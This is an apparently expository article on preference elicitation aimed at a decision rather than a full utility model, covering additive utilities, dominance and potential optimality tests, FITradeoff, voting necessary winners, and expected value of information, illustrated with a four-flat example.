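# Preference elicitation aimed at the decision rather than the full preference model

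## What it takes to learn someone's preferences

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions so as to choose well on their behalf or advise them. Decision analysts do it in interviews with managers and patients, and programmers build it into software that recommends products or plans treatments. It is difficult because people rarely have a usable description of their own preferences. A tenant who can easily say that she wants a cheap flat near the office will struggle to say how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth, and her choice may well depend on that.

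An analyst can learn someone's preferences in two ways. In *full-model elicitation*, she picks questions to learn the person's preferences accurately and completely, regardless of how they will be used, and then looks for the best option. In *decision-targeted elicitation*, she picks questions by how much their answers could improve the choice at hand, and leaves the rest of the person's preferences unexplored. Both approaches use the same basic tools.

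### Utility functions and weights

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. If a buyer's utility is 0.96 for a blue Acura and 0.82 for a silver Prius, she prefers the Acura. When outcomes are uncertain, standard decision theory ranks options by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by how probable each outcome is. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so analysts usually give the worst outcome 0 and the best 1.

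Listing a number for every outcome works for a handful of cars. But outcomes usually differ in several *attributes*, which are features such as colour, number of doors or engine power, and the combinations multiply quickly: ten attributes with three levels each give 59,049 outcomes. Analysts therefore assume some structure, most often an additive utility function:

u(x) = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂) + … + wₙuₙ(xₙ)

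Here uᵢ scores the outcome on attribute i alone, from 0 to 1, and the *weight* wᵢ is that attribute's importance relative to the others. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Boutilier's course slides, *2534 Lecture 3* (2014), give the example of a red two-door car with 280 horsepower. It scores 1.0 on colour, 1.0 on doors and 0.7 on power. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, its utility is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.85.

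An attribute's weight is meaningful only relative to the attribute's range. Ha and Haddawy (1997), in *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models*, mention a traveller whose available flights all cost between $500 and $510. She can give price a weight of zero, even if she is normally careful with money, because the prices barely differ.

The additive form assumes that a person is indifferent between any two gambles that offer the same probabilities on each attribute taken separately, which can be false. Boutilier gives the example of a buyer who prefers red for a two-door car but blue for a four-door one. Suppose one gamble gives her an even chance of a red two-door or a blue four-door, and another gives her an even chance of a red four-door or a blue two-door. Both give red half the time and two doors half the time, but she prefers the first, so no set of separate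 scores for colour and doors can represent her preferences.

Dropping the assumption means eliciting many more coefficients. In a follow-up paper, *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, Ha and Haddawy (1999) consider a more general form that lets attributes interact. It needs 2ⁿ − 1 coefficients instead of n weights, which comes to 31 for five attributes and 1,023 for ten. It seems to them that practitioners often use a simpler form even when the evidence is against it.

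### Gambles and comparisons

The classic way to measure a utility is the *standard gamble*, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The analyst offers the person a choice between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and varies the gamble's probabilities until she is indifferent. If a buyer is indifferent between getting a particular car for sure and a gamble with an 85% chance of the best car and a 15% chance of the worst, that car has utility 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.

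Health researchers ask the same question with perfect health and immediate death as the gamble's two outcomes. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, on British patients with a type of brain tumour, is a recent example. The gamble also measures attribute weights. If an outcome is best on one attribute and worst on all the others, its utility under an additive function is that attribute's weight, so the indifference probability equals the weight.

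A *comparison query* is simpler. The person chooses between two options, such as a red two-door car and a blue four-door one. The answer contains no number, but it narrows the possible weights. If the person prefers x to y, then the sum of wᵢ(uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ)) over all attributes cannot be negative, so we can rule out any weights that would make it negative.

A *bound query* lies between the two. The analyst fixes the gamble's probability in advance and asks only for a yes or no, and the answer sets an upper or lower bound on one utility.

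Questions that yield less information can be worth asking if people are able to answer them. Ha and Haddawy (1999) observe that most people can say which of two films they preferred, but few could rate the importance of the costume designer or even name a costume designer.

### Why the whole function costs so much

The most obvious difficulty is the number of outcomes. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) uses a model of prenatal testing with 108 possible outcomes, of which more than 70 remain after removing the impossible and the very unlikely. Each standard gamble takes several questions, because the analyst has to vary the probability until the person's preference flips. Even at five questions per outcome, 70 outcomes would take 350 questions. An additive utility function would reduce that number, if the person's preferences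 allow it.

These questions are also hard to answer. Chajewska and her co-authors note that people need training first, that a significant percentage still give inconsistent answers, and that fatigue limits how long an interview can usefully last. Answers also become less reliable as the questions approach the point of indifference, and the standard gamble steers every interview towards that point.

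Utilities are also personal, so an analyst has to elicit them again for each new person, whereas he or she can reuse a probability estimate, such as the risk of a medical test, for many patients.

Another problem is that the result depends on the order of the questions. Some interviewers search for the indifference point by halving the interval, some alternate between high and low probabilities, and some step down gradually. Chajewska and her co-authors cite research in which changing only this order shifted the final utilities.

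Switching to another method changes the utilities further. In a *time trade-off*, the respondent says how many years of life she would give up to live the rest in full health. Health economists typically find that standard gambles produce higher utilities than time trade-offs, and time trade-offs higher ones than a plain rating scale. The seizure study used the gamble because its researchers felt that risk would be easier to think about than trading away days of life, since seizures are short and intermittent. That reason is sensible, but the choice probably affected the values they obtained.

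This also happens outside medicine. Boutilier's slides include a well-known experiment in which people who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $5.79 to sell it, while people without one offered a median of $2.25. Both prices are reasonable measures of a mug's value to someone, but the first is more than twice the second.

If two respectable methods of full-model elicitation give the same person different utility functions, more questions by either method will make its estimate more precise but won't show which function is accurate. *Preference Programming*, a paper on decision methods for incomplete information, raises the practical concern that people may distrust a recommendation if an analyst pushes them to be more precise than they feel.

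### Asking only what the choice needs

A good choice often doesn't require the whole function, so the analyst can avoid some of this work. Benabbou and Perny (2017), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, describe the alternative as alternating between asking questions and searching for a solution, so that the person's effort goes into the preferences that matter for the problem. They cite six earlier papers that take this approach, and the three oldest show how the idea developed.

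The earliest of these papers, *A model of multiattribute decisionmaking and trade-off weight determination under uncertainty* (White, Sage and Dozono, 1984), describes weights by a set of possible values instead of exact numbers. A person can narrow the set by giving ranges or rankings, or by saying which of two real options she prefers, in which case the analyst works backwards to the weights that could explain her preference. The method also includes procedures for finding contradictions.

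People's stated preferences can easily contradict each other. *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support* (Sage and White, 1984) reprints a companion paper in which an imaginary car buyer says that safety matters more than cost, and cost more than looks. She also says she prefers one particular car to another. No weights on safety, cost and looks fit all of these statements, but withdrawing any one of them would make the rest consistent.

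The same collection contains a loop that already has the basic structure of decision-targeted elicitation. It eliminates as many options as current knowledge allows and stops if the person can now choose. Otherwise, it elicits more information and repeats. Its designers left the rule for picking the next question to future research.

A small trial that Sage and White ran of their own program, ARIADNE, suggests that the gap mattered. Eight people used it on two decisions, choosing a sports car and evaluating proposals, and compared it with SMART, an established method that requires exact numbers. Being allowed to answer in ranges seemed to lower their stress, and they got a first ranking of the options sooner. But complete sessions took 57 minutes on average, against 41 with SMART, and they found SMART easier to use. Familiarity may explain some of this, since many of them had used SMART-like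 scoring before and none had used ARIADNE. The trial was too small to settle much, but it gives no sign that accepting vague answers saves time by itself. Any saving would have to come from leaving questions out, which requires knowing which ones to omit.

Ha and Haddawy (1997) proposed a rule, which they acknowledge is a rule of thumb, for choosing which trade-off to ask about. They assume an additive function with known scores and unknown weights. If two attributes rank the remaining options in nearly the same order, asking about the trade-off between them will eliminate few options, so the program asks about the pair whose rankings disagree most. Once it has the ratio of the two weights, it merges the pair into a single attribute and repeats the process. In 500 simulated problems, the first question chosen this way eliminated on average 89% as many options as the best possible first question,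 compared with 65% for a randomly chosen pair. It was as good as the best question only 37% of the time.

They then tried it on a medical problem, managing blood clots in deep veins, with 1,022 candidate strategies scored on death, clots reaching the lungs, bleeding and cost. The program could discard all but 91 without any weights. Adding the trade-off between bleeding and lung clots cut these to 25, and adding a further trade-off with death left 4, without any question about cost.

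This is a neat demonstration, but it saves less elicitation than it appears to, because four attributes leave little to omit. The program used standard gambles to obtain the weights on the three medical attributes, and since the weights sum to 1, those three determine the fourth. Ha and Haddawy acknowledge in a footnote that they had learned the complete utility function by then.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr replaced the rule of thumb with a calculation. They represent the person's utilities with a probability distribution, which an analyst might estimate from earlier interviews with similar people. Their program can then calculate how much the answer to each question is expected to improve the decision, and ask the most valuable question first. It can stop when the expected loss from acting on the current recommendation is small enough. They tested the method on the prenatal testing model.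 An interviewer running standard gambles asks about one outcome until reaching the person's indifference point, whereas the program's successive questions will often concern different outcomes.

### Four flats

A small example shows how a question can be informative about a person and useless for her decision. A tenant has to choose one of four flats. Her adviser has scored each from 0 to 1 on three attributes, with higher scores better:

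| Flat | Cheapness | Closeness to work | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Her utility function is additive, with weights w₁ on cheapness, w₂ on closeness and w₃ on size. The adviser knows only that none of the weights is negative and that they sum to 1.

Take A and B. Subtracting one utility from the other gives

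u(A) − u(B) = (0.9 − 0.3)w₁ + (0.2 − 0.8)w₂ + (0.6 − 0.6)w₃ = 0.6(w₁ − w₂)

The two flats are equally large, so the weight on size doesn't affect which one the tenant prefers, however much she cares about space. Suppose her weights are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.9, with the 0.9 on size. Then A is worth 0.602 to her and B 0.590, and she prefers A because cheapness slightly outweighs closeness.

The adviser can ask the tenant whether she would rather have a flat that scores 1 on cheapness and 0 on everything else, or one that scores 1 on closeness and 0 on everything else. Those flats have utilities w₁ and w₂, so her answer tells the adviser which of A and B she should prefer. An analyst who wanted the full model would also want w₃, and could get it with a standard gamble. That would reveal a good deal about the tenant, but it wouldn't help the adviser choose between A and B.

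## When partial knowledge of preferences settles the choice

To choose between flats A and B, the adviser only needs to know whether the tenant gives more weight to cheapness or closeness. But the tenant has four flats to choose from, so the adviser also needs good reasons to rule out C and D. The adviser can find those reasons without knowing the exact weights, by keeping track of all the weights the tenant might have.

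### The weights that remain

Since the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, any combination of w₁, w₂ and w₃ is a point in a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). At each corner, the tenant cares about only one attribute. Let W be the set of weights consistent with her answers so far, which at this stage is the whole triangle.

Each comparison the tenant makes can remove part of W, because preferring option x to option y rules out any weights that give y the higher utility. The adviser already knows the scores, so this is a linear constraint on the weights, and a straight line across the triangle separates the weights that satisfy it from those that don't. If she puts cheapness ahead of closeness, for example, w₁ is at least as large as w₂. The line then runs from the corner (0, 0, 1) to the middle of the opposite side, (0.5, 0.5, 0), and half of the triangle is left.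 With more attributes, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

Ha and Haddawy use the same construction in their 1999 paper for utility functions in which attributes interact. Each comparison is still a linear constraint, but these functions have so many more coefficients that they expect a person might have to make a very large number of comparisons before the program could infer much. Contradictory answers, like those of the imaginary car buyer, leave W empty, which a program can detect. Working out which answer to discard is harder, and Ha and Haddawy leave that question open.

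### Whether one option always beats another

Option x *dominates* option y over W if x is at least as good as y for every set of weights in W and better for at least one. To check this, the adviser looks for the weights that are most favourable to y:

minimise Σ wᵢ(uᵢ(xᵢ) − uᵢ(yᵢ)), with w in W

This is a *linear program*, a problem of minimising or maximising a linear expression under linear constraints, and standard software solves such problems quickly. If the minimum is zero or more, no remaining weights make y better than x.

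The minimum always occurs at a corner of W, so in a small problem we can just check the corners. B scores higher than D by 0.1 on cheapness, 0.5 on closeness and 0.1 on size, and these are also its leads at the three corners of the triangle. B therefore dominates D, and the adviser can drop D without asking the tenant anything. D will stay dominated whatever she says later, because her answers only shrink W.

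Larger problems have too many corners to check. Ha and Haddawy's procedure lists them all, and its running time grows as the number of constraints raised to the power ⌈d/2⌉ − 1, where d is the number of unknown coefficients. With five interacting attributes, d is 31 and the power is 15. A linear program can find the worst corner without listing the others.

The flats have known features, but other options have uncertain outcomes. Ha and Haddawy show that a higher average score on every attribute still implies dominance if the utility function is additive. This may not hold if the attributes combine multiplicatively.

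C is a less obvious case than D, because neither A nor B dominates it. A is cheaper and larger than C, but C scores 0.2 higher on closeness, so a tenant who cared only about closeness would take C over A. B is closer and larger than C, but C scores 0.2 higher on cheapness, so a tenant who cared only about cheapness would take C over B.

### Whether an option can ever be the best

Even so, C is never the best flat. A's and B's scores average 0.6 on cheapness, 0.5 on closeness and 0.6 on size, while C scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The average is 0.1 higher on every attribute, and the weights sum to 1, so the average of u(A) and u(B) is exactly 0.1 above u(C) whatever the tenant's weights are. The better of A and B is at least as good as their average, so it beats C by at least 0.1.

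The general test is another linear program, which looks for the weights that show an option x in the best light against all its rivals at once:

maximise t, with u(x) − u(z) ≥ t for every other option z, and w in W

If the largest possible t is zero or more, x is *potentially optimal*, meaning it is best under at least one set of weights the person might have. For C, the largest t is −0.1, which occurs when w₁ = w₂.

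The averaging argument applies beyond this example. If an option isn't best for any weights in W, the theory of linear programming guarantees that some weighted average of the other options beats it for all weights in W. The average doesn't have to be an available option. The tenant can't rent a flat halfway between A and B, but the average still proves that she shouldn't rent C.

Dominance and potential optimality are easy to confuse. Hazen treated them as separate questions in the 1986 paper *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*. Ha and Haddawy give two conditions for potential optimality and describe them as equivalent, but the first requires only that no single rival dominates the option. C meets the first condition but fails the second. An adviser who relied on pairwise dominance would keep C on the list and might waste questions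 on it.

That leaves A and B. If the tenant says cheapness matters more than closeness, the remaining half of the triangle has corners at (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). At those corners, A leads B by 0.6, 0 and 0, and leads C by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. A is therefore the best flat whenever w₁ is greater than w₂. This one answer settles the choice, even though the weight on size could still be anything from 0 to almost 1.

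### FITradeoff

*A new method for elicitation of criteria weights in additive models* (de Almeida et al., 2016) introduced FITradeoff (Flexible and Interactive Tradeoff), which turns the second test into a full interview. It modifies a classic procedure that Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described in 1976, in which the analyst describes two imaginary options and adjusts one until the person is exactly indifferent between them. With n attributes, the analyst needs n − 1 of these indifference points to calculate all the weights. As with standard gambles, people find these points hard to give and are often inconsistent.

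FITradeoff keeps the imaginary options but asks only which one the person prefers. De Almeida, Frej and colleagues (2023), in *A Summary on FITradeoff Method with Methodological and Practical Developments*, describe the steps:

1. The analyst scores every option on every attribute.
2. The person ranks the weights, taking into account how widely the options differ on each attribute. This gives w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ.
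3. The program tests each option for potential optimality over the weights that remain. If only one option passes, the interview ends.
4. Otherwise, the program shows the person two imaginary options. One has an intermediate level of some attribute j, the other has the best level of the next attribute in her ranking, and both are at their worst on everything else. If she prefers the first, then wⱼuⱼ(x) > wⱼ₊₁, where uⱼ(x) is the score of the intermediate level. If she prefers the second, the inequality points the other way. The program adds the new constraint and returns to step 3.

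The person can also stop sooner if she is happy with the remaining options or can't answer any more questions.

With the four flats, the interview would end the first time it reached step 3, since the ranking shows whether w₁ is greater than w₂. To see what happens when the ranking isn't enough, suppose the tenant had also seen a fifth flat, E, that scores 0.6 on cheapness, 0.7 on closeness and 0.6 on size. She ranks cheapness first, closeness second and size third. That rules out every flat except A and E, and

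u(A) − u(E) = 0.3w₁ − 0.5w₂

So A is better if w₂ is less than 0.6 times w₁. The program might ask whether she prefers a flat that scores 0.5 on cheapness or one that scores 1 on closeness, with both scoring 0 on everything else. If she chooses the cheaper one, w₂ is less than half of w₁, and A is best. If she chooses the closer one, the ratio of w₂ to w₁ is between 0.5 and 1. That doesn't settle whether A is best, so the program has to ask again with a different level of cheapness.

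The number of questions needed depends on how close her ratio is to 0.6. If it is 0.3, one question is enough. If it is 0.61 and each question halves the remaining interval, it takes six questions to establish that E is better, and the difference is less than 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. At some point it makes more sense to stop asking and accept a small possible loss, which is the idea behind minimax regret.

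The tenant could also look at A and E and say which one she wants. FITradeoff's software originally allowed direct comparisons only to finish the interview. Since 2021, it has accepted them at any stage and added them to the constraints. If a direct comparison contradicts an earlier answer, the person decides which of the two is right and the software discards the other.

De Almeida and colleagues report that a food company used the method to choose among five suppliers on seven attributes and had its answer after two questions. The classic procedure would have required at least six indifference points. Choosing on price alone would have led the company to a different supplier.

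However, FITradeoff is only partly a form of decision-targeted elicitation. According to the 2016 paper, it sets out to collect complete information and stops early if only one option is left or the person can't go on. Its questions are about neighbouring attributes in her ranking, as in the classic procedure, and much of the saving comes from stopping early. Some researchers are now working on the choice of questions as well. *SMAA-Based FITradeoff* (Zhao, Balugani and colleagues, 2026) presents a version meant to need fewer interactions. The same group has also published a package on PyPI, *Pyfitradeoff*, with two new ways of picking the next question. One is designed to find the question that reveals most about the weights, and the other to separate the options that could still be optimal.

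### How many questions it takes

*Evaluation of Flexible and Interactive Tradeoff Method Based on Numerical Simulation Experiments* counts the questions FITradeoff needed to reach a single option in 14.4 million random problems, which gives a broader picture than individual cases like the food company's. The researchers generated 120,000 problems for each of 120 scenarios. The scenarios had 3 to 15 attributes, 5 to 70 options and one of four patterns of weights, which ranged from all equal to a largest weight ten times the smallest.

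The ranking of the weights settled the choice by itself in only 5% of problems, but it cut the list to five options or fewer in 81% and to eight or fewer in 97%.

The researchers then compared the number of further questions with two benchmarks: n − 1, the number of indifference points in the classic procedure, and 3(n − 1), which allows for two easier preference questions on the way to each point. This table shows the percentage of problems that FITradeoff solved within each benchmark. "Similar" means that the largest weight was 1.5 times the smallest, and "unequal" means that it was four times the smallest.

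| Attributes (n) | Similar weights, n − 1 questions | Similar weights, 3(n − 1) questions | Unequal weights, n − 1 questions | Unequal weights, 3(n − 1) questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 92% | 35% | 75% |
| 5 | 63% | 88% | 31% | 75% |
| 7 | 59% | 84% | 24% | 71% |
| 10 | 58% | 79% | 16% | 67% |
| 15 | 52% | 71% | 10% | 49% |

The researchers conclude that the method usually reaches a recommendation with fewer and easier questions than the classic procedure. That seems fair when the weights are similar, but rather generous when they are unequal. With five attributes, a quarter of the problems took more than 12 questions, which the researchers reckon is enough to learn all the weights exactly. FITradeoff's questions are easier to answer, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable, but an analyst who expects a short interview will quite often be wrong.

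Increasing the number of options from 20 to 70 made surprisingly little difference. It typically changed the share of problems solved within a benchmark number of questions by 1 to 6 percentage points, because most of the extra options were not serious contenders. The number of attributes mattered much more, because each attribute adds an unknown weight. With 20 options and unequal weights, 18 questions were enough to solve 97% of problems with four attributes, 68% with seven and 12% with fifteen.

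The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to how many questions an adviser will need. A few answers are enough when only a few options are in contention and the gaps between them are wide, because the adviser can then be sure of the choice while still very unsure of the weights. If many options are close together near the top, each pair may have its own threshold, like the 0.6 that separates A from E, and the person's weights are more likely to lie near one of these thresholds.

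A person can find her favourite option without a utility function by comparing two options, keeping the better one and comparing it with the next. With m options, this takes at most m − 1 comparisons, which *Testing the efficiency of two pairwise comparison methods* (2003) gives as the worst case for this kind of method. For 70 options, that is 69 comparisons. A utility function helps because each answer also provides information about options the person hasn't compared.

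Ciomek, Kadziński and Tervonen (2017), in *Heuristics for selecting pair-wise elicitation questions in multiple criteria choice problems*, describe rules for choosing which two options to ask the decision maker to compare next. One rule picks the comparison that should leave the fewest options that could still be best, and another picks the one that should leave the least uncertainty about which option is best. In experiments on artificial and real problems, their questioning procedures helped most when there were many options and few attributes.

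A full ranking needs much more information than a single choice. Once the tenant has put cheapness ahead of closeness, A comes first and D comes last, but the order of B and C is still open:

u(B) − u(C) = −0.2w₁ + 0.4w₂ + 0.1w₃

Here the weight on size does matter. Suppose cheapness counts three times as much as closeness. With weights of 0.75 on cheapness, 0.25 on closeness and 0 on size, C is ahead of B by 0.05. With weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, B is ahead by 0.04. An adviser who must produce a complete ranking would need to ask about size, even though the answer makes no difference to where the tenant should live.

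The gap widens with the number of options. A person can find the best of 20 options in at most 19 direct comparisons, but ranking all 20 takes at least 62 in the worst case, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders and each answer may rule out no more than half of those remaining. The ranking version of FITradeoff tests every pair of options for dominance after each answer, and the person can stop when the partial ranking is good enough for her purposes. Ciomek and his co-authors note in *Heuristics for prioritizing pair-wise elicitation questions with additive multi-attribute value models* (2017) that the number of answers needed for a ranking also depends on which questions the analyst asks and in what order.

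### When individual ratings are missing

After the tenant's answer, A is best for all the weights she could have. In *Elicitation Strategies for Soft Constraint Problems with Missing Preferences* (2010), Gelain, Pini and colleagues call such an option *necessarily optimal* and look for one when the person hasn't yet rated some of the possibilities.

Their example is a couple planning a honeymoon, who have to choose a destination, a means of transport and a type of room. They have rated some of these options, and some pairs of them, from 0 to 1, but six ratings are missing. A trip's score is its lowest rating. For example, flying to the Maldives and staying in a bungalow scores 0.2 because the couple rated a bungalow there 0.2.

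A program can check whether the choice is settled by solving the problem twice. The best trip scores 0.2 when every missing rating is set to 0, and 0.7 when they are all set to 1. If the two scores were equal and above zero, the best trip found with the ratings set to 0 would be necessarily optimal. They differ, so the program has to ask the couple for a missing rating. No trip can score more than 0.7. If the couple rate a standard room in the Maldives at 0.7 or higher, flying there and taking that room reaches this maximum, so the program can stop with five ratings still missing.

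The researchers tested 16 algorithms that alternate between searching and asking the person for missing ratings, mostly on random problems with ten decisions and five options each. The best algorithm that didn't rely on the person to guide the search never asked for more than about 10% of the missing ratings, while a baseline that asked for ratings at random needed nearly all of them.

The person had to think about a good deal more than 10% of the missing ratings, though, because the algorithm asks for the lowest rating among several missing ones, and she has to consider all of them to answer. In the hardest problems, she had to think about up to 60% of the missing ratings. The rule that a trip is only as good as its lowest rating also makes these problems easier. With an additive utility function, each missing rating affects the total, and one low rating is no longer enough to fix a trip's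 score.

### Elections with missing votes

The idea of a necessarily optimal option comes from research on voting. Suppose three people vote under plurality rule, where the candidate with the most first places wins. If two of them put the same candidate first, the third vote can't change the result. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) includes this example of a *necessary winner*, a candidate who wins however the missing preferences turn out. A *possible winner* is one who could still win. *Manipulative Elicitation* (2017) mentions the common criticism that there may be no necessary winner and a great many possible ones.

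An election official could save voters some trouble by asking them one at a time and stopping as soon as there is a necessary winner. In *Vote Elicitation* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm found two difficulties with this.

The first is computational. Under single transferable vote, the weakest candidate drops out in each round and that candidate's votes move to the voters' next choices. Working out whether it is safe to stop under this rule is NP-complete even when only one vote is missing, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in all large elections. It is easy under the other five rules they studied. But for four of those five, finding the smallest group of voters who would settle the result is also NP-complete, even if the official correctly predicts every vote. The exception is plurality, where the official can start with the winner's supporters and, if that isn't enough, take votes for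 the other candidates in turn until nobody can catch up.

The second difficulty is that people can learn something from being asked. Conitzer and Sandholm describe an election with three voters and three candidates, a, b and c, in which each voter approves of as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The third voter values a at 1, b at 0.25 and c at 0, so if she votes honestly, she approves only a. If no voter knows anything about the other ballots, voting honestly is her best strategy.

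Suppose the official asks one voter at a time in the most efficient order, and the voter knows that order. If her turn comes last, she can infer that the first voter approved only c and the second approved b and c. Since c already has two approvals, a cannot win. If she falsely approves b as well, b ties with c, and a random tie-break gives her an expected utility of 0.125, compared with 0 from an honest ballot. A tenant has no such reason to mislead her adviser, because nobody else's preferences affect which flat she gets.

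Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the problem disappears if voters learn nothing except that the official has asked them. That is hard to arrange, since voters can infer something about how many people have already voted even from the time of day. If the official asks for a ballot in parts, each new question to a voter must also depend only on that voter's own earlier answers. This can make elicitation less efficient, because the official can't use other voters' answers to decide what to ask next.

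## How much an answer is worth to the decision

The set W contains every combination of weights the tenant might have, but doesn't indicate which are likely. An adviser can use W to show that a question might change the choice, but not how likely a change is or how much the tenant would gain from it. To work those out, the adviser needs to assign probabilities to the combinations.

### Treating preferences as uncertain quantities

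Decision theory assigns probabilities to uncertain events, such as whether a medical test will miss a disease. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, point out that it traditionally ignores uncertainty about what the utilities are, and they propose treating utilities as random variables too. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the utility functions the person might have, and updates it after each answer. If answers are always accurate, the analyst only has to give probability zero to the utility functions that contradict the answer, and the others keep their relative probabilities.

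Some medical centres already have the data for a good prior, because they collect patients' utility functions to work out whether new treatments are worth their cost. The tenant's adviser has no such records, so we'll start with a uniform prior, in which every point in the triangle of possible weights is equally likely.

Choosing under this kind of uncertainty takes no new theory, because the adviser can simply pick the option with the highest expected utility. With an additive utility function, that means scoring each option with the average weights:

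EU(x) = E[w₁]u₁(x₁) + E[w₂]u₂(x₂) + … + E[wₙ]uₙ(xₙ)

Under the uniform prior, each of the tenant's three weights averages 1/3. Flat A therefore has an expected utility of (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3 = 0.567, and B has the same expected utility, (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.567. C has 0.467 and D has 0.333. If the tenant had to sign a lease now, the adviser could recommend either A or B, and her expected utility would be 0.567.

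### Expected value of information

Suppose the adviser asks a question q before recommending anything. Whatever answer r the tenant gives, the adviser will update the probabilities and recommend the option that then has the highest expected utility. The adviser can't know the answer in advance, but can average over the possible answers. The *expected value of information* (EVOI) is this average minus what the adviser could expect without asking:

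EVOI(q) = Σᵣ P(r) maxₓ EU(x | r) − maxₓ EU(x)

Let's apply this to the question "A or B?". The tenant will say A if w₁ is greater than w₂, which is true in half of the triangle. That half has corners at (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the average point of a triangle is the average of its corners, so the average weights become 0.5, 0.167 and 0.333. With those weights, A is worth

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.167 + 0.6 × 0.333 = 0.683

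If she says B, the averages for cheapness and closeness swap places, and B is worth

0.3 × 0.167 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.333 = 0.650

The two answers are equally likely, so the adviser can expect 0.667 after asking, compared with 0.567 before. The question has an EVOI of 0.1.

No other question could be worth more than "A or B?". If the tenant could state all her weights exactly, the adviser would recommend A whenever w₁ was greater than w₂ and B whenever it was smaller, which is what the adviser does after asking "A or B?". Perfect information about her preferences is therefore also worth 0.1, and no series of questions can add more than perfect information would.

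EVOI can be zero but never negative. To see why, let x* be the option the adviser would choose now. An answer may raise or lower the expected utility of x*, but these changes cancel out on average, because the current estimate already allows for every possible answer. That lets us rewrite the formula as

EVOI(q) = Σᵣ P(r) [maxₓ EU(x | r) − EU(x* | r)]

The bracket is what the adviser gains by switching away from x* after hearing r. It can't be negative, since the adviser is free to stay with x*. If x* would still be at least as good as everything else after every possible answer, all the brackets are zero and the question is worth nothing, however much the adviser would learn about the tenant.

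A question is therefore valuable only if there is a fair chance that the answer changes the choice and the change is worth making. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) describes how a question can fall short on either count. Utilities for outcomes that can't happen have no bearing on the decision, and even a relevant utility may make so little difference that it isn't worth the effort of finding out. Because EVOI is measured in units of utility, an analyst who can put the effort of answering on the same scale can subtract it from the EVOI to see whether the question is worth asking.

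The formula is *myopic*, meaning that it values each question as if the adviser had to decide right after the answer. It can therefore undervalue questions that are useful only in combination.

### Information gain

An analyst who wants the full model needs a different measure. The usual one is *information gain*, the expected fall in the entropy of the weights. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and it is commonly counted in bits. Cutting a uniform distribution down to half its area removes one bit. If answers are always accurate, a yes-or-no question with probability p of a yes has an information gain of

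−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A yes-or-no question yields the most information about the weights, one bit, when both answers are equally likely, as they are for "A or B?" under the uniform prior.

Another such question is "Is the weight on size above 0.293?" The adviser could put it to the tenant as a bound query by asking whether she would prefer a flat that is best on size and worst on everything else, or a gamble with a 29.3% chance of a flat that is best on everything and a 70.7% chance of one that is worst on everything. The part of the triangle where the weight on size, w₃, is above a threshold t is a smaller copy of the whole, with sides 1 − t times as long, so its share of the area is (1 − t)². That share is one half when t = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293.

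If the tenant says yes, the average weight on size rises to 0.529, and cheapness and closeness average 0.236 each. A and B are then each worth 0.576. If she says no, size averages 0.138 and the other two average 0.431 each, so A and B are each worth 0.557. The adviser can expect ½ × 0.576 + ½ × 0.557 = 0.567, the same as before, so the EVOI is 0. A and B are still tied after either answer, so the adviser still has no basis for choosing between them.

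Finding w₃, the weight on size, to the nearest hundredth would yield more than six bits and still be worth nothing. The question "Is the weight on cheapness above 0.293?" yields only one bit, but its EVOI is 0.088, because a tenant who gives cheapness a lot of weight probably gives it more weight than closeness. The three one-bit questions are equally informative about the tenant's weights, but they are worth 0.1, 0.088 and 0 to her decision.

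With a uniform prior, no question has a higher information gain than "A or B?", so an adviser who chose by information gain might still ask it by luck. With a more realistic prior, choosing by information gain can lead to a bad question. Suppose the adviser knows from earlier clients that 90% of tenants care more about cheapness than closeness, and has no other reason to favour particular weights. A is now the clear favourite. The table compares three questions the adviser could ask.

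| Question | Information gain | EVOI |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.47 bits | 0.02 |
| B or C? | 0.97 bits | 0 |
| Is the weight on size above 0.293? | 1 bit | 0 |

The first question yields little information because the tenant will very likely answer "A". But there is a 10% chance that she answers "B", and switching to B would then gain her 0.2 on average, so the question is worth 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

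Asking her whether she prefers B or C would not change the adviser's recommendation of A, even though both flats are on her list and her answer is hard to predict. There is a 40% chance that she prefers C, but if she does, she must care a great deal about cheapness, and A is even better for her. If she prefers B, the chance that B is the best flat for her rises only from 10% to about 17%, and A remains the better bet.

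One possible fix is to measure entropy about which option is best instead of entropy about the weights. Under the uniform prior, the adviser needs one more bit to know which flat is best. "A or B?" supplies that bit and the question about size supplies none of it, which agrees with EVOI. This is an improvement, but it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose A scored 0.55 on cheapness and 0.54 on closeness, and B had the same two scores reversed. "A or B?" would still yield a full bit, but its EVOI would be less than 0.002, because the tenant would lose almost nothing by ending up in the wrong flat.

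### Advising on prenatal tests

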